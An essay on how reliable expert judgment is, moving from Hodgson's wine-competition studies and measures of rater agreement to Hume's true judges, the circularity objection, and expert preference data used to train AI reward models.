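# Expert taste and its reliability: Hume's true judges, blind wine tasting, and expert preference data for AI

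## What connoisseurs claim, and how their judgment can be tested

A connoisseur is someone whom others credit with finer discrimination and sounder judgment than most people have in some art or product, such as music, prose or wine. Philosophers have long asked whether connoisseurs' verdicts deserve special trust. David Hume argued in 1757 that there is a standard of taste, which can confirm one person's response to a work and condemn another's, and that it lies in the joint verdict of a few well-qualified critics, the "true judges". Experimenters took up the question much later. Many of their studies use wine, because one bottle fills several glasses, so a taster can be served the same wine twice without knowing it.

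Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a winery in Fieldbrook, California, wondered how the same wine could win a gold medal at one competition and fail badly at others, according to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*. His 2009 paper, *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, examined the results for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won gold in at least one, and 84% of those gold winners received no award in at least one other.

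Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Even fairly good juries would produce some of this scatter, because a wine that enters six contests has six chances to win a gold through luck and six to miss a medal through bad luck. Another of Hodgson's results is stronger evidence. Golds at different competitions were statistically independent, so a wine that won gold at one was no more likely than the others to win gold at the next.

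Joe Roberts, a wine educator and blogger, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* that Hodgson had lumped well-run contests together with poor ones. On this view, a gold medal from a good contest would mean something and would look random only when pooled with results from poor contests. Roberts may be right, but he also conceded that buyers have no way to find out which contests are good. Lists of medals can't settle the matter, because the same lists could come from juries that differ in skill, from judges who all score erratically, or from consistent judges who like different wines. A laboratory can measure a wine's alcohol, acid and sugar very precisely but not its quality, so the judges themselves have to be tested.

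### Detecting, describing and ranking

Someone who claims to be a good judge of wine may be claiming to notice differences that other people miss, to describe correctly what is in the glass, or to rank wines by quality. People easily credit someone who has shown one of these abilities with the others. The three claims need to be separated because only the first two can be checked against facts about the wine.

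Detection is the easiest ability to test. An experimenter can pour three glasses, two of them from the same bottle, and ask for the odd one out. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time, and a taster who can tell the difference will do better. An experimenter can also add a known amount of a substance and see who notices it. The 2025 review *How we learn to like* describes an experiment in which Bende and Nordin added citral, which smells of lemon, to eugenol, which smells of cloves. Experts noticed the lemon at concentrations too low for other people to detect. The same review finds less support for the idea that experts have lower detection thresholds in general, meaning that they can notice fainter concentrations of any smell. Experts more often have an advantage in telling smells apart and naming them.

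Naming smells is part of describing them, and here too the experimenter knows the right answer, because they chose what went into the bottle. In the studies the review covers, wine experts were better than novices at naming everyday smells and the smells of wine faults. The skill is uneven, though, as Bende and Nordin's experts did better than the public on lemon, orange, cinnamon and lilac, but not across the whole range of household smells.

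Published tasting notes are harder to test because they mix statements that could turn out false with statements that couldn't. *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* (2016) reprints a note on a 2001 Batard-Montrachet, a white Burgundy, that credits the wine with "chewy buttered popcorn flavors" and calls it a street-walker that makes up for a lack of class. A chemist could check the popcorn claim, at least in part, by testing for diacetyl, a compound that smells strongly of butter, but there is no such test for class. The note also predicts how long the wine will keep, which an owner could partly test by storing a bottle and tasting it later. Florid notes like this may give a misleading picture of experts, since the article also cites studies in which experts used more concrete words.

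Nothing measurable in a wine can show whether a taster has ranked it correctly, except partly in the case of faults. The musty smell of a corked wine, for example, comes from a compound that chemists can measure, and almost nobody wants to drink one. Price and past medals can't validate a ranking of sound wines, because they depend on earlier verdicts of the same kind. Passing the tests of detection and description does earn a taster some credit, since it's hard to judge fairly what one can't perceive. But accurate perception doesn't guarantee good taste. A piano tuner, for example, can hear that a string is slightly flat and still have dull taste in music.

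### Consistency, agreement and validity

Researchers have no set of correct answers about quality to check verdicts against, so they compare verdicts with one another. Repeat consistency is how closely a judge's verdicts match when the same item is judged twice. Agreement between judges is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same items match. Validity is whether a verdict tracks the quality it is supposed to measure, which is what a buyer or a competition organiser wants to know.

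Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, uses "reliability" to mean a judge's consistency when rating the same wine again and "consensus" to mean agreement between judges, and treats both as necessary for expertise in wine judging. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, instead use "reliability" to mean how well an assessment distinguishes between patients.

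Consistency is necessary for good judgment but not sufficient, as an invented example shows. Two judges, Ada and Bruno, score four wines out of 20. They taste each wine twice and give it the same score both times, so the table needs only one number for each pair of scores. Both then attend a course whose teacher prizes the flavour of oak, and they taste each wine twice more, again with no difference between the two scores. Wine Z is the oakiest of the four and wine W the least oaky. The table's second column gives each wine's true quality, which no real tasting can supply.

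| Wine | True quality | Ada, before | Bruno, before | Ada, after | Bruno, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 18 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| X | 16 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Y | 14 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Z | 12 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 17 |

Before the course, each judge is perfectly consistent, but the two do not agree with each other at all. Ada happens to be exactly right, but without the second column, the numbers give no reason to favour Ada over Bruno. After the course, both judges rank all four wines in the same order, which is the reverse of the correct one. An organiser who saw only the scores would surely prefer to hire the pair after the course.

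The usual measure for scores like these is correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. Ada's and Bruno's scores correlate at 0 before the course and at 1 after it, even though Bruno then marks every wine a point lower than Ada. If a gold medal requires 18 points, that gap means Ada awards one and Bruno awards none.

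Consistency is also worthless if a judge gives every wine the same score, such as 15. A research summary from UC Davis, a University of California campus with a well-known wine department, describes a study that checked for this by comparing how much each judge's scores varied for the same wine with how much they varied between wines. Most of those judges were consistent even though they gave different wines widely different scores.

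Inconsistency limits how closely judges can agree. If each judge's first and second scores correlate at only 0.5, and the errors are independent, then one judge's scores should correlate with another's at no more than about 0.5, even if the two have identical tastes. Low agreement between judges may therefore come from inconsistent scoring rather than different tastes.

Many verdicts are choices rather than scores: gold or no gold, this story or that one. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of such choices, so researchers often report kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on which 0 is the level that chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement:

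kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17 of them, or 85%. One obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on about 52% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.69. When the two options are equally likely, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4.

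### Blind tasting and replicates

None of these measures means much if the judges know which wine they are drinking. Two tasters who recognise a famous label may give the wine the same high score because of what they know about the producer. The standard precaution is blind tasting, in which the judges don't know the producer, price or label, though they can usually still see the wine's colour. At a 2026 competition that Ohio State University describes, volunteers poured the wines and the judges knew them only by code number.

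Tasting blind doesn't make the judges' verdicts independent, however. On the second day in Ohio, the judges discussed the top wines, category by category, before voting for their favourites. That may be sensible for picking a winner, but it makes the votes a poor measure of agreement, because a persuasive judge can change the others' minds.

Repeat consistency can be tested with replicates, where a judge is given the same item again without being told. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, gave panels of four judges at the California State Fair a run of 30 wines in which three of the glasses came from a single bottle. Using one bottle matters because two bottles of the same wine can differ, and a judge who scored them differently might be right. Only about one judge in ten kept the three glasses within a single medal group.

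Studies of repeat judgments commonly assume that the order of the repeats makes no difference, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain. That may be reasonable for an obstetrician rereading a recording, but it's more doubtful for a taster, since palates tire and a dry wine tastes sharper after a sweet one. A replicate test counts these effects as the judge's inconsistency, along with any carelessness. That seems right for assessing medals, because the winery can't choose when its wine is tasted, but it also means that a judge with a good palate can do poorly on the test.

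### The same problem in AI training

AI developers face the same problems when they want a model to write well. No program can check whether one story is better than another the way it can check a sum, so developers pay experts to compare two pieces of writing and train models on their answers. They then depend on the experts much as a competition depends on its jury. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen brought up an advertisement offering poets $150 an hour. It was placed by Mercor, a company Foody runs that recruits experts for AI labs. Asked how to recognize a good poet, Foody said that this was much of the challenge, and that one wants some consensus among exceptional people but probably not too much. But consensus only shows that experts agree with each other, as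 Ada and Bruno did after their course.

This training usually uses pairwise preferences, in which a rater chooses the better of two outputs. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a study of AI storytelling, professional screenwriters read the background to a story and two candidate versions, chose one, and wrote down their reasons. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so a rater may prefer one of two stories even when both are bad.

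Lambert also gives an example that happens to separate description from ranking. An AI model wrote two short poems about a goldfish, one of them under the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g. A few lines of code can check whether each sentence starts with g, but they can't check Lambert's passing remark that the other poem is weaker.

Developers train a reward model on many such preferences until it can score new outputs roughly as the raters would. They then use its scores to train the model that does the writing. If the raters share a bias, the reward model will tend to learn it too, and the ordinary test may not expose it. *Rewarding Creativity* measures a reward model's accuracy as the percentage of 500 story pairs on which it prefers the story that the screenwriters preferred. This measures agreement with experts, which is evidence of validity only to the extent that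 the experts' own verdicts are valid.

Experts also disagree about machine-written text. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, but correcting for chance gives a kappa of only 0.43. All three picked the same report in 57.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Agreement was highest on law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.50, and lowest on the arts, at 0.35.

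## Hume's account of the true judges

Hume wrote his essay on taste to fill out a planned book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two essays, on suicide and the immortality of the soul, and his publisher told him that the rest was too thin to bind and sell. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred corrections to the essay on taste, mostly to the punctuation, but never changed its argument.

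### Why some responses must count for more than others

Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* by observing that people disagree about beauty even more than they seem to. Everyone who speaks English praises elegance in writing and condemns affectation, because praise and blame are part of what those words mean, but critics disagree about which books are elegant. Hume describes a standard of taste as a rule that could reconcile these differing responses, or provide "at least, a decision" between them.

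He then gives the case against any such standard. An opinion refers to something outside the person who holds it, so if a thousand people have different opinions about the height of a mountain, at most one of them is right. A sentiment, Hume's word for a feeling such as pleasure or displeasure, refers to nothing beyond itself. Someone who enjoys a poem isn't making a claim about the poem that could turn out to be false. A thousand different responses to the same poem may therefore all be right, and arguing about its real beauty is as pointless as arguing whether a food is really sweet or bitter.

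Hume accepts that beauty is not a quality in things themselves, but he points out that nobody treats all tastes as equal when two works are far apart in merit. Calling John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, the equal of Milton would seem as wrong as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume thought it just as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, but plenty of readers today would put Bunyan first. So a strong feeling that a ranking is absurd can't itself be the standard of taste.

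Hume looks for the standard of taste in human nature. He thinks people are alike enough for certain qualities to please them and others to displease them. When one of these qualities fails to have its usual effect, something is probably wrong with the person or the circumstances, just as a man with a fever can't judge flavours. Hume compares beauty to colour, which he takes to exist only in the senses. People still call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour. In the same way, the true beauty of a work would be what people feel about it when their faculties are sound, provided that they mostly feel the same. That proviso is a claim about how people actually respond, and if people with sound faculties responded very differently from one another, Hume would have no standard to offer.

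Even a critic with sound faculties needs good conditions. Hume compares the finer emotions to small springs in a machine, which the slightest disturbance can throw off. Anyone testing the beauty of a work must choose a suitable time and place. They also need "perfect serenity of mind", collected thoughts and proper attention to the object, and if any of these is missing, Hume says, the "experiment will be fallacious". He seems to mean "experiment" fairly literally, and his conditions amount to a short protocol. His defenders can also use these conditions to excuse a critic's awkward verdict, because nobody can prove that the critic was perfectly serene at the time.

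### Sancho's kinsmen

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine that people expected to be excellent. One tasted it, thought it over and called it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approved, apart from a taste of iron. Everybody laughed at them. But when people emptied the cask, they found an old key with a leather thong tied to it at the bottom.

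The kinsmen had detected something in the wine that everyone else had missed. For Hume, a taster can have a delicate palate without any proof of it. He says the kinsmen's palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the cask, although the bystanders would have been harder to convince.

The key confirms only that the kinsmen could detect and describe what was in the cask. It can't show that a taste of leather makes a wine worse. Windsor (2023) notes in *Not Circular* that the story doesn't link tasting the leather to judging the wine's quality. Hume needs such a link because he holds that some qualities are naturally fitted to please or displease. On Windsor's reading, a person with delicate taste in the arts picks out those qualities, even when they are faint or mixed with others, and feels the pleasure or displeasure they are fitted to produce.

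Hume's rules of art are generalisations about what has pleased people everywhere. He compares producing such a rule to finding the key in the wine barrel, which proved the tasters in his example right. When a good critic and a bad one disagree about a poem, the good critic can state a principle that the bad one accepts, illustrate it with passages that the bad one already enjoys or dislikes, and then show that it applies to the disputed poem too. Hume says the bad critic must then conclude that the fault is his own.

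In Windsor's modern example, two visitors to the National Gallery in London argue about which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is much too large, and the other admits missing it. Windsor thinks Hume's "must" is too strong, because rules of art have exceptions and an oversized hand might not be a fault in a cubist painting. But if the first visitor kept noticing such things, the second would have good evidence that the first had more delicate taste.

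Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, compared Hume's version of the story with the original and found that Hume had changed it. In Cervantes, the kinsmen only report the tastes of iron and leather, whereas in Hume each says the wine would be good except for one flaw, so each is partly wrong because he missed the flaw the other noticed. Hume defines delicacy as having organs so fine that nothing escapes them, and by that definition neither kinsman quite has it. Shelley concludes that perhaps no human being does. A less strict reader could say that both men had good palates that missed some things, which also roughly describes how wine experts did in the smell tests.

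### The five marks

Hume's true judge has good sense and a delicate taste, has practised and made comparisons, and is free from prejudice. Windsor, following the philosopher Peter Jones, describes practice and comparison as procedures for improving taste, and assigns good sense and freedom from prejudice to reason. That leaves delicacy as the only one of the five that belongs to taste itself. Hume also describes what goes wrong when a critic lacks each of them. He measured nothing himself, but an experimenter could look for signs of each failure.

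A critic without **delicacy** notices only the coarse and obvious qualities of a work. Hume suggests testing a palate with a mixture of small ingredients rather than with strong flavours. A delicate taster should be able to name the parts of the mixture. Delicacy also involves feeling, so if an editor slipped two flat lines into a good poem, a delicate reader should both notice them and like the poem less.

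Without **practice**, a critic's verdict comes with "confusion and hesitation". Newcomers to an art can say at most whether they liked a work as a whole. With experience, Hume says, they learn to praise or blame each part in the right degree, and eventually can judge any performance "without danger of mistake". This comes close to implying that practised critics will be consistent, since a judge who gives the same work two different grades must have been wrong at least once. Practised critics should also make finer distinctions than beginners, but only in the art they have practised.

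Hume adds that even an experienced critic should go over an important work more than once. A first reading involves a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides how the parts are related, and some florid writing pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. This makes it harder to test Hume's theory by having critics judge the same thing twice, since a critic who rereads a novel and changes their mind may be doing what he recommends. A fair test would let critics get to know a work and then check whether their later verdicts became stable. A competition judge who takes one quick pass through dozens of wines doesn't give any of them the attention Hume asks for. However, a judge who doesn't know they are tasting the same wine again can't be revising a first impression of it.

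Hume thinks that critics without practice in **comparison** admire frivolous beauties that are better called defects. The crudest painting has some brightness of colour, and the most vulgar ballad has some harmony, so either could delight someone who had met nothing better. (Hume's example of such a person is "a peasant or Indian", which itself reflects prejudice, a fault he criticises in his next paragraph.) If he is right, showing people better work should lower their opinion of mediocre work. Hume also wants critics to have compared works admired in different ages and nations. A critic trained on a single school might only learn to like what that school produces, as Ada and Bruno learned to like oak.

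**Prejudice**, according to Hume, perverts a critic's natural sentiments and takes away all the critic's authority. To avoid it, critics must forget any friendship or quarrel with the author and attend only to the work. They must also put themselves in the position of the audience for whom the author made it, so someone reading an ancient speech has to imagine standing in the crowd that first heard it. The first requirement is easy to test by hiding the author's name, since an unprejudiced critic's verdict should stay the same. But hiding everything about a work's origin would make the second requirement impossible to meet. A critic who thinks better of a speech after learning when and to whom the orator gave it may be judging well, though it's hard to say the same of a critic who thinks better of a wine after learning its price.

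A critic who lacks **good sense** can't appreciate design and reasoning, which Hume considers the highest beauties. Such a critic can't hold the parts of a long work in mind and see how they fit together, or judge whether the work achieves its purpose, which for oratory is to persuade and for history to instruct. An experimenter could test for good sense by swapping two scenes of a play and seeing who objects. Hume also claims that a sensible person with experience of an art can nearly always judge its beauty, and that people without a sound understanding almost never have good taste. If so, experienced critics who reason well about other things should also judge art well. This is a bold prediction, and it may be wrong, since some brilliant people seem to have terrible taste.

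Windsor doubts that the list is complete, and cites Víctor Durà-Vilà's argument that a true judge sometimes also needs courage to champion a work against the prejudices of the time. It is also not clear that every art calls for all five marks. People too intoxicated to have much good sense may appreciate some dance music best, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them first.

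### The joint verdict and blameless difference

Hume thinks most people lack at least one of the marks of a true judge, so such judges are rare even in the most cultivated ages. He requires a joint verdict rather than a single judge's because judges can disagree without any of them being at fault.

Hume recognises two sources of such blameless difference. One is temperament, which changes with age. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, when his passions are warm, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Hume says people choose a favourite author as they choose their friends, because of a likeness of character, and that it would be useless to argue them out of it. The other is the manners of a reader's own age and country. Modern readers find it hard to warm to ancient stories in which princesses fetch water and kings cook their own dinners. French and English audiences don't enjoy a comedy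 by Terence whose heroine never comes on stage.

Hume sets limits to this tolerance. A critic may prefer comedy to tragedy, but one who condemns everything except comedy is making a mistake. Allowances for foreign manners also stop at morality. If a poet describes cruelty without any sign of disapproval, Hume counts this as a real defect in the poem, even in Homer. He is more forgiving of a poet's false religious beliefs, which he excuses as long as they don't become bigotry or superstition. It isn't obvious that he can draw the line at morality. Ideas about cruelty also vary with age and country, so a critic from another century might say Hume was treating the morals of his own time as part of the standard of taste.

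Shelley explains how a joint verdict helps to settle a disagreement. Suppose two people disagree about a novel and a true judge sides with the first. The second can reply that the difference is blameless and that the judge happens to share the first person's temperament. This reply becomes less convincing as more true judges side with the first person, but it remains possible, because a single dissenting true judge would show that the difference was blameless. Shelley says that certainty would require the agreement of every true judge, including those who are dead, not yet born or merely possible.

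Hume allows that critics can differ blamelessly because of temperament, age or country, so two critics who give a novel different marks may both be good judges. These differences can't explain why a critic contradicts himself about two glasses of the same wine poured a few minutes apart, since none of them changes in that time. Hume could still blame a tired palate or a wandering mind, but then the tasting would have failed his own conditions for a fair trial, and the verdict wouldn't count. Whether a critic repeats his own verdicts is therefore a cleaner test of Hume's theory than whether critics agree with each other.

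Readers of Hume disagree about how much blameless difference he allows. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), a blog essay, discusses Shelley's later article *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges*, in which Shelley claims that "true judges will never disagree". On Shelley's reading, the young man enjoys Ovid more than the older man does, but both judge Ovid to be good. The blog essay's objection is that Hume never says so. Shelley has some support in the text, because Hume introduces blameless differences as differences in the degree of people's praise or blame. If Shelley is right, good critics could have different favourites and give different scores, but they should still agree about which works are good.

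### Rules or verdicts

When Hume first describes the standard, he mentions both a rule and a decision, and scholars have argued about which he meant. The rules are those of art, and he gives hardly any examples in the essay, though he gives some in his other writings. Windsor quotes one, that painters and sculptors must balance their figures because an unbalanced figure makes the viewer think of falling and pain. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, quotes another, that dramatists should not give a suffering hero an indifferent friend, whose calm might spread to the audience.

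Friday contrasts Hume with earlier neo-classical critics, who thought a work could be bad for breaking the rules even if its audience enjoyed it. John Dryden, for example, held that people could enjoy a bad play. For Hume the rules only summarise what pleases, so a feature that gives pleasure can't be a fault, even if it breaks a rule. His example is Ariosto, an Italian poet who mixed comic and serious styles and kept interrupting his stories. Hume thinks Ariosto pleases readers in spite of these habits, through clear expression and lively invention. But if readers turned out to enjoy the interruptions, Hume would give up the rule against them.

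Shelley opposes the view of Jeffrey Wieand, who, on Shelley's account, took the rules to be the real standard and judges' verdicts to be only a practical guide to them, because judges can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Timothy Costelloe as another scholar who favours the rules. Shelley thinks that Hume wanted both but preferred rules, which would be more useful because a rule about some property can help settle every dispute in which that property matters, whereas a verdict settles only one. But Hume described the judges and never worked out the rules, and Shelley says that Hume's confidence lay in the verdict.

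Windsor gives the rules the smaller role of helping to identify people with delicate taste, who then judge whole works. This seems to fit Hume's text best, since he calls the judges' joint verdict the true standard and spends most of his effort on the judges. It also makes sense in itself, because a rule can establish that the disciple's hand is too big, but no list of such points can settle how good the painting is.

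### Real critics or ideal ones

Later philosophers introduced the phrase "ideal critic", which Hume never uses, and they disagree about whether it describes his true judges. Shelley and Costelloe think that true judges are perfect beings who never disagree, or at least never in a way that makes one of them wrong. Shelley's main argument is that if any true judge can be wrong about a work, then all of them could be wrong about it at once. Their joint verdict could then be wrong, so it couldn't be the standard. Since Hume says that it is the standard, Shelley concludes that true judges must be incapable of error, which no human being is.

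Paul Guyer, Stephanie Ross, Elisa Galgut and Durà-Vilà all reject this reading, in different ways. Ross takes the critics to be real people who improve their perception through practice and comparison and whose judgments can guide everyone else. In *Hume's Aesthetic Standard* (2012), Galgut likens them to common law judges. The comparison is helpful because such judges make mistakes and overrule one another, yet their decisions still build up into a body of law.

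Guyer (2005), in *The Standard of Taste and the "Most Ardent Desire of Society"*, begins with an idea from the philosopher Stanley Cavell that suggests an answer to Shelley's argument. Cavell held that speakers of a language jointly give its words their meanings, and he thought that Hume's critics similarly help a community form its taste. Any one speaker of English can misuse a word, but all of them can't misuse it together, because their joint use determines its meaning. If taste works this way, each critic can be wrong without the joint verdict being wrong. But languages split and change, so a standard made this way might hold only for one community at one time, and Hume wanted one that held across countries and ages.

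Much of what Hume says about true judges sounds like a description of actual people. He calls them rare but says that they are easy to pick out in society by their sound understanding, and that they win others over to the works they admire. He also says that where to find such critics is a question of fact. But Shelley can point to Hume's definition of delicacy, which nobody meets, and to his habit of calling the marks of a true judge perfections.

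Shelley admits that the ideal reading leaves Hume with a dilemma. If true judges are real, Hume has to deny the obvious fact that all critics make mistakes and often disagree. If they are ideal, there are no actual joint verdicts, and a list of the marks of a true judge doesn't settle disputes. Shelley still thinks that people's preference for some critics' judgment over others' suggests that they believe in a standard, whether or not they can reach it.

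Malcolm Budd's objection applies to both readings. Budd, whom the blog essay quotes, accuses Hume of "blithe optimism" and sees no reason why two people with all five marks should feel the same about a work. The blog essay imagines an excellent film critic who finds *Citizen Kane* melodramatic and overblown. She has seen it several times in different circumstances, so one bad viewing can't explain her verdict. A defender of Hume might insist that she must lack one of the marks, but if the only evidence is her disagreement with other critics, the defender has assumed what Hume set out to show.

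The choice between the two readings determines what experiments can prove. If true judges are real people, evidence about real people counts for or against the theory. The theory can allow for occasional lapses and differences of temperament, but it would be strong evidence against it if well-qualified critics, working in good conditions, regularly gave the same item very different grades. Someone could always reply that these critics weren't true judges, as with the film critic. Measuring the five marks separately from the verdicts would prevent this reply. Researchers could then test whether people who have more of the marks repeat their own verdicts more reliably and agree with one another more often.

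If true judges are ideal, no actual judge's inconsistency counts directly against them, any more than a badly drawn triangle counts against a theorem. But nobody can consult an ideal judge, and it may be impossible to work out what one would say. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people are unlikely to know reliably how even an idealised version of themselves would respond to a work. Experiments still bear indirectly on the ideal reading. The reason to expect perfect critics to agree is Hume's claim that human beings share the same basic responses, and only real human beings can supply evidence for that. If critics agreed more closely the nearer they came to having all five marks, it would be reasonable to suppose that perfect critics would agree completely, but otherwise it would be hard to justify that expectation.

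## How anyone could tell who the true judges are

After describing the true judge, Hume asks how anyone could tell one from a pretender. He calls the question embarrassing because it seems to bring back the uncertainty his essay was meant to remove. He answers that whether someone is a true judge is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". People may disagree about whether a particular critic has good sense or is free from prejudice, but they can argue about it with evidence, as they would about any other fact. He thinks everyone agrees that such a character is worth having.

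This moves the argument from the poem to the critic. Two readers who can't agree whether a poem is beautiful might still agree that its reviewer has read a lot of poetry, or that he is related to the poet. But this helps only if people can establish such facts without first deciding which poems are good, and many philosophers have doubted that they can.

### The circle

The philosopher Peter Kivy set out the problem in 1967, in three steps that Windsor quotes. Good works of art are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with Hume's five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. If someone asks why a novel is good, the answer is that the best critics admire it, but what makes them the best critics is that they admire novels like this one.

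Kivy thought that Hume could mostly avoid circular reasoning, because only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good. People can find out whether a critic reasons well by testing them on subjects other than art. For delicacy, Kivy turned to another essay, in which Hume says that delicacy of taste closely resembles "delicacy of passion", a tendency to feel the events of one's life very strongly. If the two usually go together, people could identify delicate critics by their emotional reactions in everyday life.

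Windsor thinks delicate passions are a poor guide to delicate taste. Hume recommends cultivating a delicate taste as a remedy for delicate passions, which would be odd advice if the people who needed it already had such taste. The two also seem to be different abilities, since someone who takes bad news very hard hasn't noticed anything that other people missed. Windsor seems right, as many easily upset people are poor judges of poetry. That leaves Kivy without an independent test of delicacy, the mark that matters most for taste.

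Other defenders of Hume have tried to accept the circle. Jeffrey Wieand argued that it affects only what people can know. True judges might exist, and their verdicts might settle what is beautiful, even if nobody could identify the judges. But then the standard would be useless, and Windsor adds that there would be no reason to believe in it. James Noxon argued that the circle describes history, because works survive through the efforts of people who love them, and connoisseurs make their names by appreciating those works. That may well be how reputations form, but astrologers could build reputations among themselves in the same way, so a reputation formed like this doesn't show that someone is a true judge.

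### The regress

Kivy also saw that escaping the circle leads to a second problem. Saying that someone has good sense both describes and approves of them, so identifying a true judge still requires a value judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether a critic's responses rest on "the right comparisons". A critic who has read four hundred romance novels has made many comparisons, and calling them the wrong ones looks like another judgment of taste. If it takes a good judge to make that judgment, someone has to identify that judge too, and so on.

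Windsor replies that practice and comparison require only enough works of enough kinds. These works should include bad ones, because a critic who knew only masterpieces wouldn't know how much blame a poor work deserves. Anyone can count the works and see how varied they are, so one can call the romance reader's experience too narrow without criticizing romances. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how much variety is enough.

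It's also unclear why these five marks, rather than some others, qualify a person to judge art. Hume says everyone agrees that they do. Windsor finds this hard to believe, and suggests replacing the single standard with separate "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and idea of a good critic. That seems plausible for arts as different as cubist painting and dance music, but it doesn't help a newcomer decide which world is worth entering.

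### What lasts

Windsor's own way out of the circle is to start with works instead of critics, so that no one needs to know in advance who the true judges are. Hume points out that Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and is still admired in Paris and London. Philosophers call this the test of time. On Windsor's reading, the works that pass it supply the rules of art, and those rules help identify people who notice merits and faults that others miss. Those people can then judge other works.

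Lasting admiration for a poem is worth taking seriously. A poet's friends, rivals and countrymen may praise or attack the poem for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. Hume thinks that such reputations collapse when foreigners or later generations read the work, because they don't share those motives. Later readers have biases too, but if the biases differ from one age to the next, they should tend to cancel out.

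That argument assumes that people in each age judge independently, which is often untrue. Many people read Homer because their teachers did. Hume says that people of delicate taste influence others, which helps their approval spread, and that each convert to a great writer leads to another. So on his account, critics help produce the lasting admiration that Windsor wants to use to identify them.

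Windsor discusses such a case. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and didn't recover until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit his rediscovery to one art critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes durable and general. This breaks the logical circle, because nobody has to define a lasting work by reference to critics. But it leaves the evidence weaker than it looks, because people who follow one critic's lead are not judging independently.

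New works are even harder, because a novel published this morning hasn't had time to pass or fail the test. Windsor's account implies that people should use old works to find the judges and then ask those judges about new ones, much as a shopkeeper might check a scale with known weights before using it. This should work when the new work is like the old ones. A critic who can hear a weak line in Virgil will probably hear one in a new epic, but may misjudge a work that breaks with everything before it.

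The early history of Impressionism shows how hard it can be to recognize a prejudiced judge at the time. Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who collected his friends' pictures, died in 1894 and left the French state more than seventy works, many of them by Monet, Renoir, Pissarro and Cézanne. Jean-Léon Gérôme, an influential painter of the older school, reportedly said that accepting "such filth would be a blot on morality" (Cutting, 2003). After years of negotiation, the state took 38 pictures and turned down the rest. Gérôme certainly had practice, and he must have compared a great many paintings. A defender of Hume could say that he was prejudiced, and he probably was, but that was much easier to see once Impressionism was widely accepted.

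### Quality or familiarity

Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, used Caillebotte's collection to test a less flattering explanation of why works last. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even when they don't remember the encounters, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If this applies to art, the public will like the pictures that museums and publishers keep showing them, which gives museums and publishers good reason to keep showing those pictures.

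Cutting paired each of 66 works from the collection with another picture by the same artist, similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell's libraries for 20 months and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, and some pictures only twice.

Next, 166 students looked at each pair for about eight seconds and chose the picture they liked better. They chose the more widely reproduced one 59% of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. The preference tended to be stronger for pairs with a larger gap in reproductions, measured on a logarithmic scale (correlation 0.54). Students who had taken art history showed the same preference as those who hadn't. A small group of academics and graduate students, who recognised nearly a fifth of the pictures they saw, chose the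 more widely reproduced one 57% of the time.

These results don't show that frequent reproduction caused the preference, because publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often. Cutting also tested children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art, and they chose the more often reproduced picture only 51% of the time. That fits Cutting's explanation, but it also fits Hume's, since Hume would expect children without practice to miss the better picture. The children seemed to prefer bright colours, which is roughly what Hume says of people who have never seen good painting.

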